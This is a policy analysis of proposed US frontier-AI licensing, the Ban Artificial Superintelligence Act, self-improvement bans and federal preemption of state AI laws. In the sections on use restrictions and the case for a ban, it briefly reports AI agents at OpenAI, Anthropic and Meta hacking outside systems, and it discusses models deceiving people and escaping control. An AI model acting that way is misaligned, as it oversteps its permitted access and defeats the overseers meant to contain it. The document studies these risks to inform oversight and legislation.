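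Aircraft certification relies on well-understood physics. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing should meet in service and check that it survives 1.5 times that load. The regulator approves the design, and every aircraft built to it should behave the same way. Salvador credits this process for limiting deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines, even though American officials had certified the aircraft type.

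No comparable theory predicts how an AI model will behave in situations its developers haven't tested. Guha and colleagues add that tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell similarly argue that FDA-style approval fits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and many companies are involved in building and using each system. They still see a possible role for such approval once governments have learned from milder rules and testing has improved.

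A nuclear operator needs permission both to build a reactor and to run it. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. If two cooling pumps each fail once in 100 emergencies, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail once in 10,000. That estimate is too low if one flood can disable both pumps. The problem is worse for AI safeguards. A model's training and a separate filter might each stop 99 per cent of harmful requests, but an attacker's trick that defeats one may also defeat the other.

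A nuclear regulator can require physical protection for reactors without knowing the exact chance of an accident, and an AI regulator could take the same approach. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of licensing, suggests cutting dangerous models off from outside networks and preventing their weights from leaving the developer's computers. Inspectors can check whether a company has taken such measures, which makes it more practical to base a training licence on security.

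Regulators could also base a release licence on specific capability tests, such as whether a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network. Nobody can measure an accident rate for models like those for drugs, so a licence couldn't depend on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistent criteria for acceptable risk as an open problem for researchers, developers and regulators. A law requiring proof that a model is "safe" would therefore leave officials to choose the standard themselves.

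Regulators would also have to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has begun to let makers of these devices obtain advance approval for specified future changes. Because a program that analyses X-rays performs a single task, the FDA can identify in advance which changes matter. This would be harder for a general-purpose model, because an update may change its behaviour in thousands of tasks. If a developer updated its model every month and each version needed a 30-day review, the developer would nearly always have a version waiting for approval.

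### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If a review catches half of such flaws and the developer fixes them, the review is worth $500 million. It is worthwhile only if the review and the delay together cost less than that.

Suppose also that each day of delay costs the public $20 million, because people have to keep using an older, less useful model. If we ignore the cost of running the review, the longest delay worth accepting depends on the chance of a flaw.

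| Chance of the flaw | Expected loss | Value of the review | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | $50 million | 2.5 days |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $500 million | 25 days |
| 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | 250 days |

The NSA's 30-day review would cost slightly more than it is worth at 0.1 per cent, but would be worth more than eight times its cost at 1 per cent. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. A delay that long would be too costly even at 1 per cent.

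The answer depends on a probability that current tests can't establish, as does the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk. It also depends on how many of the flaws the review catches. If it catches only a tenth, the 25 days in the middle row fall to five.

The case for licensing would depend less on the assumed probability if Congress shortened the delay. If officials did most of their work during training, as in Salvador's design, the review might hold up release by only a few days. Congress could also limit full reviews to models that are clearly more capable than any on the market, since a model with familiar abilities is less likely to bring a new danger.

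### Competition, open weights and state power

Licensing may protect the companies that already lead the market. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and they note that the pharmaceutical industry is known for limited competition. But AI has no close equivalent to the research and clinical trials that account for most of a drug's cost, and a law can exempt small developers. Still, a slow application process can hurt newcomers even if the fee is low, so fixed deadlines for licensing decisions would help them more than lower fees. A start-up that spends $3 million a day and has no other product would lose $90 million during a 30-day wait, while an established rival could keep selling its existing model.

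A release licence is hardest on developers that publish their model weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator has good reason to demand more evidence before release and to test whether users can easily remove the safeguards. Outside researchers would then have fewer models to study, which Guha and colleagues warn would make flaws harder to find. A tiered licence could reduce this problem by giving approved researchers access to a model that is too dangerous to publish. Licensing would not stop Americans from downloading unlicensed weights from abroad, so the case for restricting open models is weaker if foreign developers publish equally capable ones.

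Critics also fear that companies will come to control the regulator. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. American aviation officials relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX. A government authority would at least have no contract to lose by displeasing a developer, unlike an independent verification organization under the FRONTIER Act. Officials can also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a benefit they delayed. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help with both problems, since outsiders could see whether similar models got similar treatment.

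Licensing can also give the government too much power. Officials who can refuse a release could demand favours in return for approval, such as changes to how a model answers political questions. This is a particular risk under Jayapal's plan, because members of Congress would vote on whether individual companies may operate. S. 2938 would also let the Department of Energy collect the weights of the most advanced models, which would give spies another place to steal them from.

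The government already has some of this leverage through export controls, which it has used to restrict two Anthropic models. Clear criteria and a right to appeal to a court would limit abuse of the licensing power, but criteria can be clear only where regulators can measure what matters. Officials would have much less room for favouritism if a licence depended on named tests and security measures rather than on their overall view of a model's safety.

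### Free speech and the limits of an agency's authority

Some developers would probably challenge a licensing requirement as a violation of their First Amendment right to free speech. The best-known case concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project in the 1990s. Federal law required a licence to export such software, and Bernstein argued that this stopped him from publishing and teaching his own work. A district court agreed that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. The case left no binding precedent, but appeals courts in two later cases held that code can be both speech and a working tool.

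Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not model weights. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn the developer's opinions, and the weights instruct a machine, as object code does. The argument is plausible but untested. A developer could answer that a language model's function is to produce speech, so a court can't separate the tool from the expression. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect much of what people write with the help of a model.

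Mark and Scher think a release licence could survive even if the First Amendment applies, as long as it had proper procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision by the censor and quick review by a court. The American AI Security Act's deadline would help meet this test. A licence built on S. 2938's testing programme would need a deadline, which the present bill lacks. Mark and Scher think a rule making AI research secret would be harder to defend, because courts almost always reject direct bans on publication.

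Under the courts' major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. If a president created a licensing system by reading an old trade or energy law too broadly, the courts could therefore strike the system down. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

Congress would also have to write the new law precisely. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A statute that licensed models that are "safe enough" would invite years of lawsuits, but one that listed every test would soon be out of date.

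Normal rulemaking is also slow, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them before changing a rule. Mark and Scher consider the constraints on rulemaking the largest legal obstacle to licensing AI. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article by Guha and colleagues, estimates that setting up a dedicated agency and its standards would take months, if not years. Congress could speed up later changes by writing the harms, the deadlines and the right of appeal into the statute and giving the agency a faster procedure for updating the tests.

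## Restricting uses, pausing development and banning superintelligence

A prohibition rules something out from the start, whereas a licensing law lets a developer proceed once an authority approves. Legislators writing a prohibition therefore have to define exactly what they are forbidding. Proposals in Congress would forbid particular uses of AI, particular capabilities, further development for a limited time, or a whole class of systems.

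| What the law forbids | Example | When it ends | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Letting AI launch nuclear weapons | When Congress repeals it | What the system controls and who gives the order |
| A capability | Building AI that can help design a biological weapon | When Congress repeals it | Results of tests on the model |
| Development for a time | Training models above a compute threshold | When a stated condition is met | Computing clusters and training records |
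| A class of system | Building artificial superintelligence | When Congress repeals it | How the system compares with people overall |

### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons is among the easiest use restrictions to write, because only the government has the weapons and a launch is a single identifiable act. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 already makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The provision sets no penalty for ignoring this policy.

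Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill S. 4113, introduced on 17 March 2026, would bar the Department of Defense from giving AI control of a nuclear launch. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also restrict the department's use of AI to monitor or target people inside the United States. It would prohibit autonomous lethal force unless people closely oversee the system and the Secretary of Defense personally grants a written waiver.

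Even under a launch ban, AI could influence a president's decision to launch, because that decision relies on warnings from satellites and radar. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had made that judgment instead and a leader had had ten minutes to act on it, a human would still have given any order to fire, but the AI's assessment would have been decisive. A better rule would also require people to check such a warning against a second source.

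Use restrictions do little about AI that acts without instructions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, doing so was already illegal, and nobody at the company had chosen to use them that way. To prevent that kind of incident, a law has to restrict what developers build or how they contain it.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

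The bill defines superintelligence in two parts, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed the wording of the first part in September. Their summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". That is a much higher bar, since a system could match people at many tasks years before it surpassed them at most. The second part covers AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

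The Act would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally.

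The Standard reports that the pause would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above the 10^25 threshold, or deploying unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, so the bill needs an exception for repairs. A president who disliked the new department could also keep the pause legally in force by leaving its posts empty, although the same president might not enforce it.

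After the pause, a licensing system would apply to the advanced models that remained legal. Companies would submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Some company decision-makers, and individuals not acting for a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

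The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence abroad through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue the agreements. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries' agreement.

### Which systems the definitions cover

A model might draft contracts, interpret medical notes and write software as well as professionals do, but be unable to cook a meal or wire a house. It would probably count as superintelligence under the 3 September wording, because it matches people across a broad range of tasks. It would probably be legal under the 23 September wording, which requires a superintelligence to exceed people, unless it had a precursor trait or could disempower humanity.

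It is unclear whether a model slightly better than professionals would count as superintelligent. Physical trades might count among the domains, since wiring a house includes cognitive work such as figuring out why a circuit fails. A developer could then divide manual work into 50 trades, treat all writing as one domain, and conclude that its model exceeds people in only a small minority of domains. The phrase "human cognitive performance" also doesn't specify which humans. Current chatbots probably know more law and chemistry than the average adult, but the best lawyers and chemists are much harder to surpass.

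Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, defines the same term differently. According to Congress Docket, its definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. A system that only answered questions one at a time might therefore fall outside it, whereas the first part of the Ban Act's definition depends on performance alone. The definition matters more in the Ban Act because a misjudgment could lead to prison, while S. 2938 uses the term mainly to tell officials what to study.

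The ban on precursor traits would apply to a current model that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. It would probably also apply to leading commercial models. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they wrote that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which the bill lists as precursor traits. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies have already developed, which seems right given the quoted wording.

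Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide expects some existing chatbots to stay legal. A small, old chatbot might have none of the listed traits. But the deception trait could cover many systems, because even a chatbot that plays the murderer in a detective game and denies the crime is deceiving the player, at least in a loose sense. The bill also covers possession, so someone who had downloaded an open model with a listed trait might have to delete it.

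The sponsors apparently expect companies to repair many of these models, because the department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". That could work for a model's knowledge of toxins. The ability to speed up AI research seems harder to remove without also removing much of the model's skill at programming and mathematics.

Narrow systems are easier to classify under the first part of the definition. A chess program that beats every grandmaster exceeds people in only one domain, so it isn't superintelligent. A program that designs viruses better than any virologist is also narrow, but it might meet the second part. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes that part as covering systems able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The program only designs the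 virus, and somebody else has to make it, so a court could decide either way. The weapons trait would probably cover the program regardless. Congress would then have to decide whether to exempt laboratories that use such a program to develop vaccines.

### The case for a ban, premise by premise

The sponsors do not set out a formal argument, but their case needs roughly these premises:

1. Companies could build artificial superintelligence in the foreseeable future.
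2. They don't know how to keep it under control.
3. Losing control of it could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
4. Milder rules would not reliably prevent this.
5. A ban would make it much less likely.

The best recent evidence for the first premise is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. AI handles well-specified tasks best, so the estimate doesn't establish that progress will continue to superintelligence, but the premise requires only a serious possibility that it will. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, banning it would do no harm, although the pause and the ban on precursor traits would still have large downsides.

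For the second premise, the sponsors cite the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and a similar case at Meta, where a misconfigured test gave a model internet access and it hacked another company. Anthropic also warned in its stock-market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (quoted in Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Companies that struggle to contain current models probably couldn't contain much stronger ones today. But they might learn to, so this evidence supports a pause better than it supports a permanent ban.

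The third premise relies mostly on expert opinion. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also supports the bill, thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Both know the technology well, but nobody has observed a superintelligent system, and experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. Supporters can reply that even a small chance of existential catastrophe would justify drastic measures.

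The weaknesses of the other instruments give the fourth premise some support. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders may come too late, and a licensing authority can't yet test whether a frontier model is safe. Banning a whole class of systems avoids having to prove that any one of them is safe. Officials would still need to determine whether a system belonged to the class by comparing it with people across most domains, which is at least as hard as testing it for specific dangers. The precursor traits partly solve this problem because officials can test for them one by one. Testing for them may also let officials act earlier, which matters if a system could escape control soon after becoming superintelligent.

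The precursor list is the most useful part of the bill, but it also most needs rewriting. Congress could replace "greatly accelerate" with a stated amount and define the hacking trait by whether a model can break into a particular realistic test network. Without more precise definitions, courts might refuse to enforce the criminal penalties, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid.

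### What a permanent ban would give up

Superintelligence might cure diseases or make energy far cheaper. A ban would mean giving up those benefits, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on what happens during the delay.

Suppose a superintelligence that people can control is worth 100 units to humanity, and a catastrophe does 2,000 units of harm. Building it now carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Waiting ten years reduces the benefits to 95 units, and research during that time may or may not reduce the danger.

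| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110 |
| Wait ten years, research succeeds | 1% | 0.99 × 95 − 0.01 × 2,000 = about 74 |
| Wait ten years, research fails | 10% | 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −114.5 |
| Never build | 0% | 0 |

Whether it is better to delay building the technology or never build it depends on whether research can make it safer, which nobody knows in advance. A sensible law would therefore stop construction and let a later decision depend on the results. A permanent ban can do this, because Congress can repeal it. Lifting the ban would take a new act of Congress, while the department could end the pause by issuing its rules.

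Research on how to control AI has to continue either way, and it often requires modifying advanced models or working with ones that hack and deceive. The pause would forbid modifying the advanced models, and the precursor ban would forbid possessing the deceptive ones, so the bill could prevent the research that might eventually make the ban unnecessary. An exemption for supervised safety research would fix this, though developers would have an incentive to describe ordinary research as safety research.

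Casar stresses that much of AI would remain available and is excited about its potential for "medical breakthroughs". The pause would not cover a specialised medical program below the compute threshold, but it might cover a general-purpose model that helps doctors and biologists. Supporters therefore can't answer this objection only by pointing to narrow tools.

### China and other competitors

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to calls for an emergency session of Congress on AI by warning that "we will lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which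 would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* raised the same objection in the spring, saying that China was not slowing down.

Supporters have a good answer on superintelligence itself. If nobody can control such a system, the country that builds it first gains no advantage, because it loses control first. Representative Ro Khanna, who supports the Sanders bill, argues in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* that China doesn't want to lose control of its models either, and that self-improving AI poses a greater risk to more closed societies.

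But that answer assumes the second premise, and a Chinese leader who thought superintelligence could be controlled would still want to build it. It also doesn't work for the pause, because models trained with more than 10^25 operations can already write software and find security flaws. A country that kept improving them while the United States stopped would gain economic and military advantages.

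Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. As a compromise, Congress could ban superintelligence immediately and make a long pause on ordinary frontier models depend on similar steps abroad. This would put American companies at less of a disadvantage, but it would give China more influence over when the pause began.

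### Prison for researchers

The sponsors compare their 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits someone who sets out to build a system that can overthrow the government, but it fits an AI researcher less well. A person who enriches uranium to weapons grade knows what it is for, while a researcher may not know what her model can do until she has trained and tested it.

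The recklessness requirement gives a researcher some protection. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so she would probably not be guilty if her model unexpectedly learned to hack. But once her own tests revealed the ability, she would knowingly possess a banned system, so her safest course might have been not to test for it. A short period in which developers could report a trait and secure the model without prosecution would remove the incentive to avoid testing.

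A milder penalty, such as a fine, might not deter a company that hopes to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from superintelligence, because the company could treat it as a business expense. Shareholders would bear that expense, but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. The threat of prison is therefore easier to defend for executives who order a prohibited project than for the researchers who work on it.

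The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares much of the sponsors' concern but did not endorse their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI. Seeking such an agreement first would answer the objection about China better than a domestic pause does, but it would leave American companies free to continue until the talks succeeded. Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

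### Banning self-improvement alone

A narrower bill could ban recursive self-improvement without banning superintelligence itself. Khanna announced plans for such a bill in late September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, identifies it as the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI at least until federal safeguards existed. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, a new agency would write and enforce safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework also targets recursive self-improvement.

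Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These penalties would be clearer than those in the Sanders bill, because an engineer can tell whether she is switching off logging even if she can't tell whether her model is close to superintelligence.

Casar now favours a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement for the new Congress, and thinks it might attract some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so a shorter version would need its own definition.

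Khanna's description, "AI that can train itself", would be too broad for a statute. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero trained itself to play chess in 2017, using only games against itself, and posed no threat. The description could also be too narrow. If an AI system did nearly all the research for its successor and a person only started the training, the company could claim that a human had trained it. Khanna says the technology he wants to ban doesn't exist yet, whereas the sponsors of the Sanders bill say AI can already automate research. They disagree partly about how little human involvement there must be before the ban applies.

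Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating what companies do instead of what their models can do. For instance, it could forbid companies to let an AI system start a large training run, change a frontier model's weights or alter its safeguards unless a named employee had reviewed and approved the step. Embedded auditors could compare the approvals with the computer logs. An employee could approve 500 changes in an hour without really reviewing them, so the auditors would also have to check how long each review took and whether the employee could explain the change.

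## Whether federal law should override state law

California, New York and Illinois have written their own AI safety rules, so any federal law on frontier AI has to settle what happens to state rules. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by barring states from legislating on a subject, even where no conflict exists.

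A federal rule can be a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. People in the AI debate usually call these a "floor" and a "ceiling". The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. Federal nutrition labeling rules are a ceiling, because a state may not require packaged food to carry a label that differs from the federal one.

Congress also has to choose between overriding state rules on AI development and overriding state rules on AI use. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if New York required a certain safety test during training, customers in all 50 states would get a model that had gone through it. Rules on use are easier to keep local, since a company can withdraw a hiring tool from Colorado and still sell it in Texas. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers instead of particular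 models, has drafted a statute that would give developers one national set of rules and let states regulate how AI is used.

### What the state laws require

The three state laws place most of their duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and earn more than $500 million a year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
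| Publish a risk plan and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| File ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. The laws overlap so much that one set of procedures can satisfy all three. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

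The state laws have weaknesses that a federal law could fix. *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary (Bullock 2026), reports that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't expressly let any agency write such standards for AI, so auditors paid by the companies they audit will have to work out what the phrase means.

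### Attempts to override state law, 2025–26

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium covered both development and use, and would have replaced the state rules with almost nothing. States that refused to comply would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband funding, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general objected. A late compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and added an exemption meant to protect child-safety laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

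President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

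A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but federal pressure may have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports much like California's. The White House called his bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

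The effect is harder to see nationally. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 a year earlier. The number of laws fell only from 121 to 109, and he found no clear sign that the threat to broadband funding determined which states held back.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it describes as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", Biometric Update reports. States also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalise developers when other people misuse their models. General child-protection laws would remain.

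### Why the June draft satisfied neither party

Bullock writes that Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill that overrode state laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and on 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act. The draft would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, it would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years.

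The draft defined development broadly, as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is ready. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so the phrase's reach is uncertain. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, while federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Court held that federal law overrode the ban because the ban effectively dictated how slaughterhouses operated.

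By the same reasoning, the draft might displace Idaho's law on how chatbots treat children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office said the draft would also displace a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

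Many Democrats and their allies thought this overrode far too much. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix reports. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Two union presidents gave the bill a "hard no". Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state measures in court.

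The draft overrode too little state law for Republicans who wanted what the White House had requested. States could still regulate the use of AI, so companies would still have to follow many of the state laws on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots. The draft also imposed audits, although the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). NetChoice, an industry group, complained that the audits would put trade secrets at risk.

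The sponsors could not have won over every Republican by overriding more state law. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Democrats also objected to it, and the 99–1 vote suggests that other Republicans did too.

### From a narrower maximum to a minimum

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on the subjects the bill regulates. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, protections for minors and rules on government purchases.

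Under this wording, federal law would be much less likely to override the Idaho law. *ICYMI*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied and titled its 2026 assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

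If federal law preempts state law only on a list of subjects, a state could not require a developer to report an accident, but it could apparently still forbid training without a permit, because the list doesn't mention licences or bans. A developer would argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, and a court might agree. Congress should settle this in the text of the statute, because a state licence would burden a company much more than another incident report.

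On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum. It would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal law. She has not yet published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### An Illinois audit under the three texts

Suppose Congress passes one of these texts on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois starts requiring audits. Company A earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI over the past 36 months. Company B earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over the same period. Both have trained frontier models, so Illinois would require both to hire auditors.

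| Federal text | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Federal audits twice a year. Illinois can't enforce its audit until 2030. | The same as Company A. |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal audit every year and an IVO. The Illinois audit goes if "new" covers it. | No federal audit. The Illinois audit goes if "new" covers it. |
| Trahan's November version | A federal audit and an IVO. The Illinois audit stays only if it is more protective. | The Illinois audit stays. |

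The Future of Privacy Forum lists the Illinois law among those the June draft would affect most. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave the law alone, but the Forum's assessment is more convincing because much of what an auditor would check happens before a model's release. Federal audits would begin by January 2028, when Illinois's audits were due to start. The federal audit requirement and the freeze on state law would both end in January 2030 unless Congress renewed them, and Illinois could then enforce its law again.

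Whether the FRONTIER Act would override Illinois's audit duty depends on the word "new" in the Act's preemption clause. Illinois could argue that the duty is not new, since the governor signed it in July 2026. A developer could reply that the duty binds nobody until 2028, and that the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law, SB 315, as one of the clause's targets. Congress could settle the question by replacing "new" with a cutoff date.

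If the developer won, Company B would not have to undergo any outside audits. Its spending is below the Act's $1 billion minimum, and Illinois could no longer require audits itself. Illinois's attorney general could opt in to enforcing the federal duties, but those don't include an audit duty for Company B.

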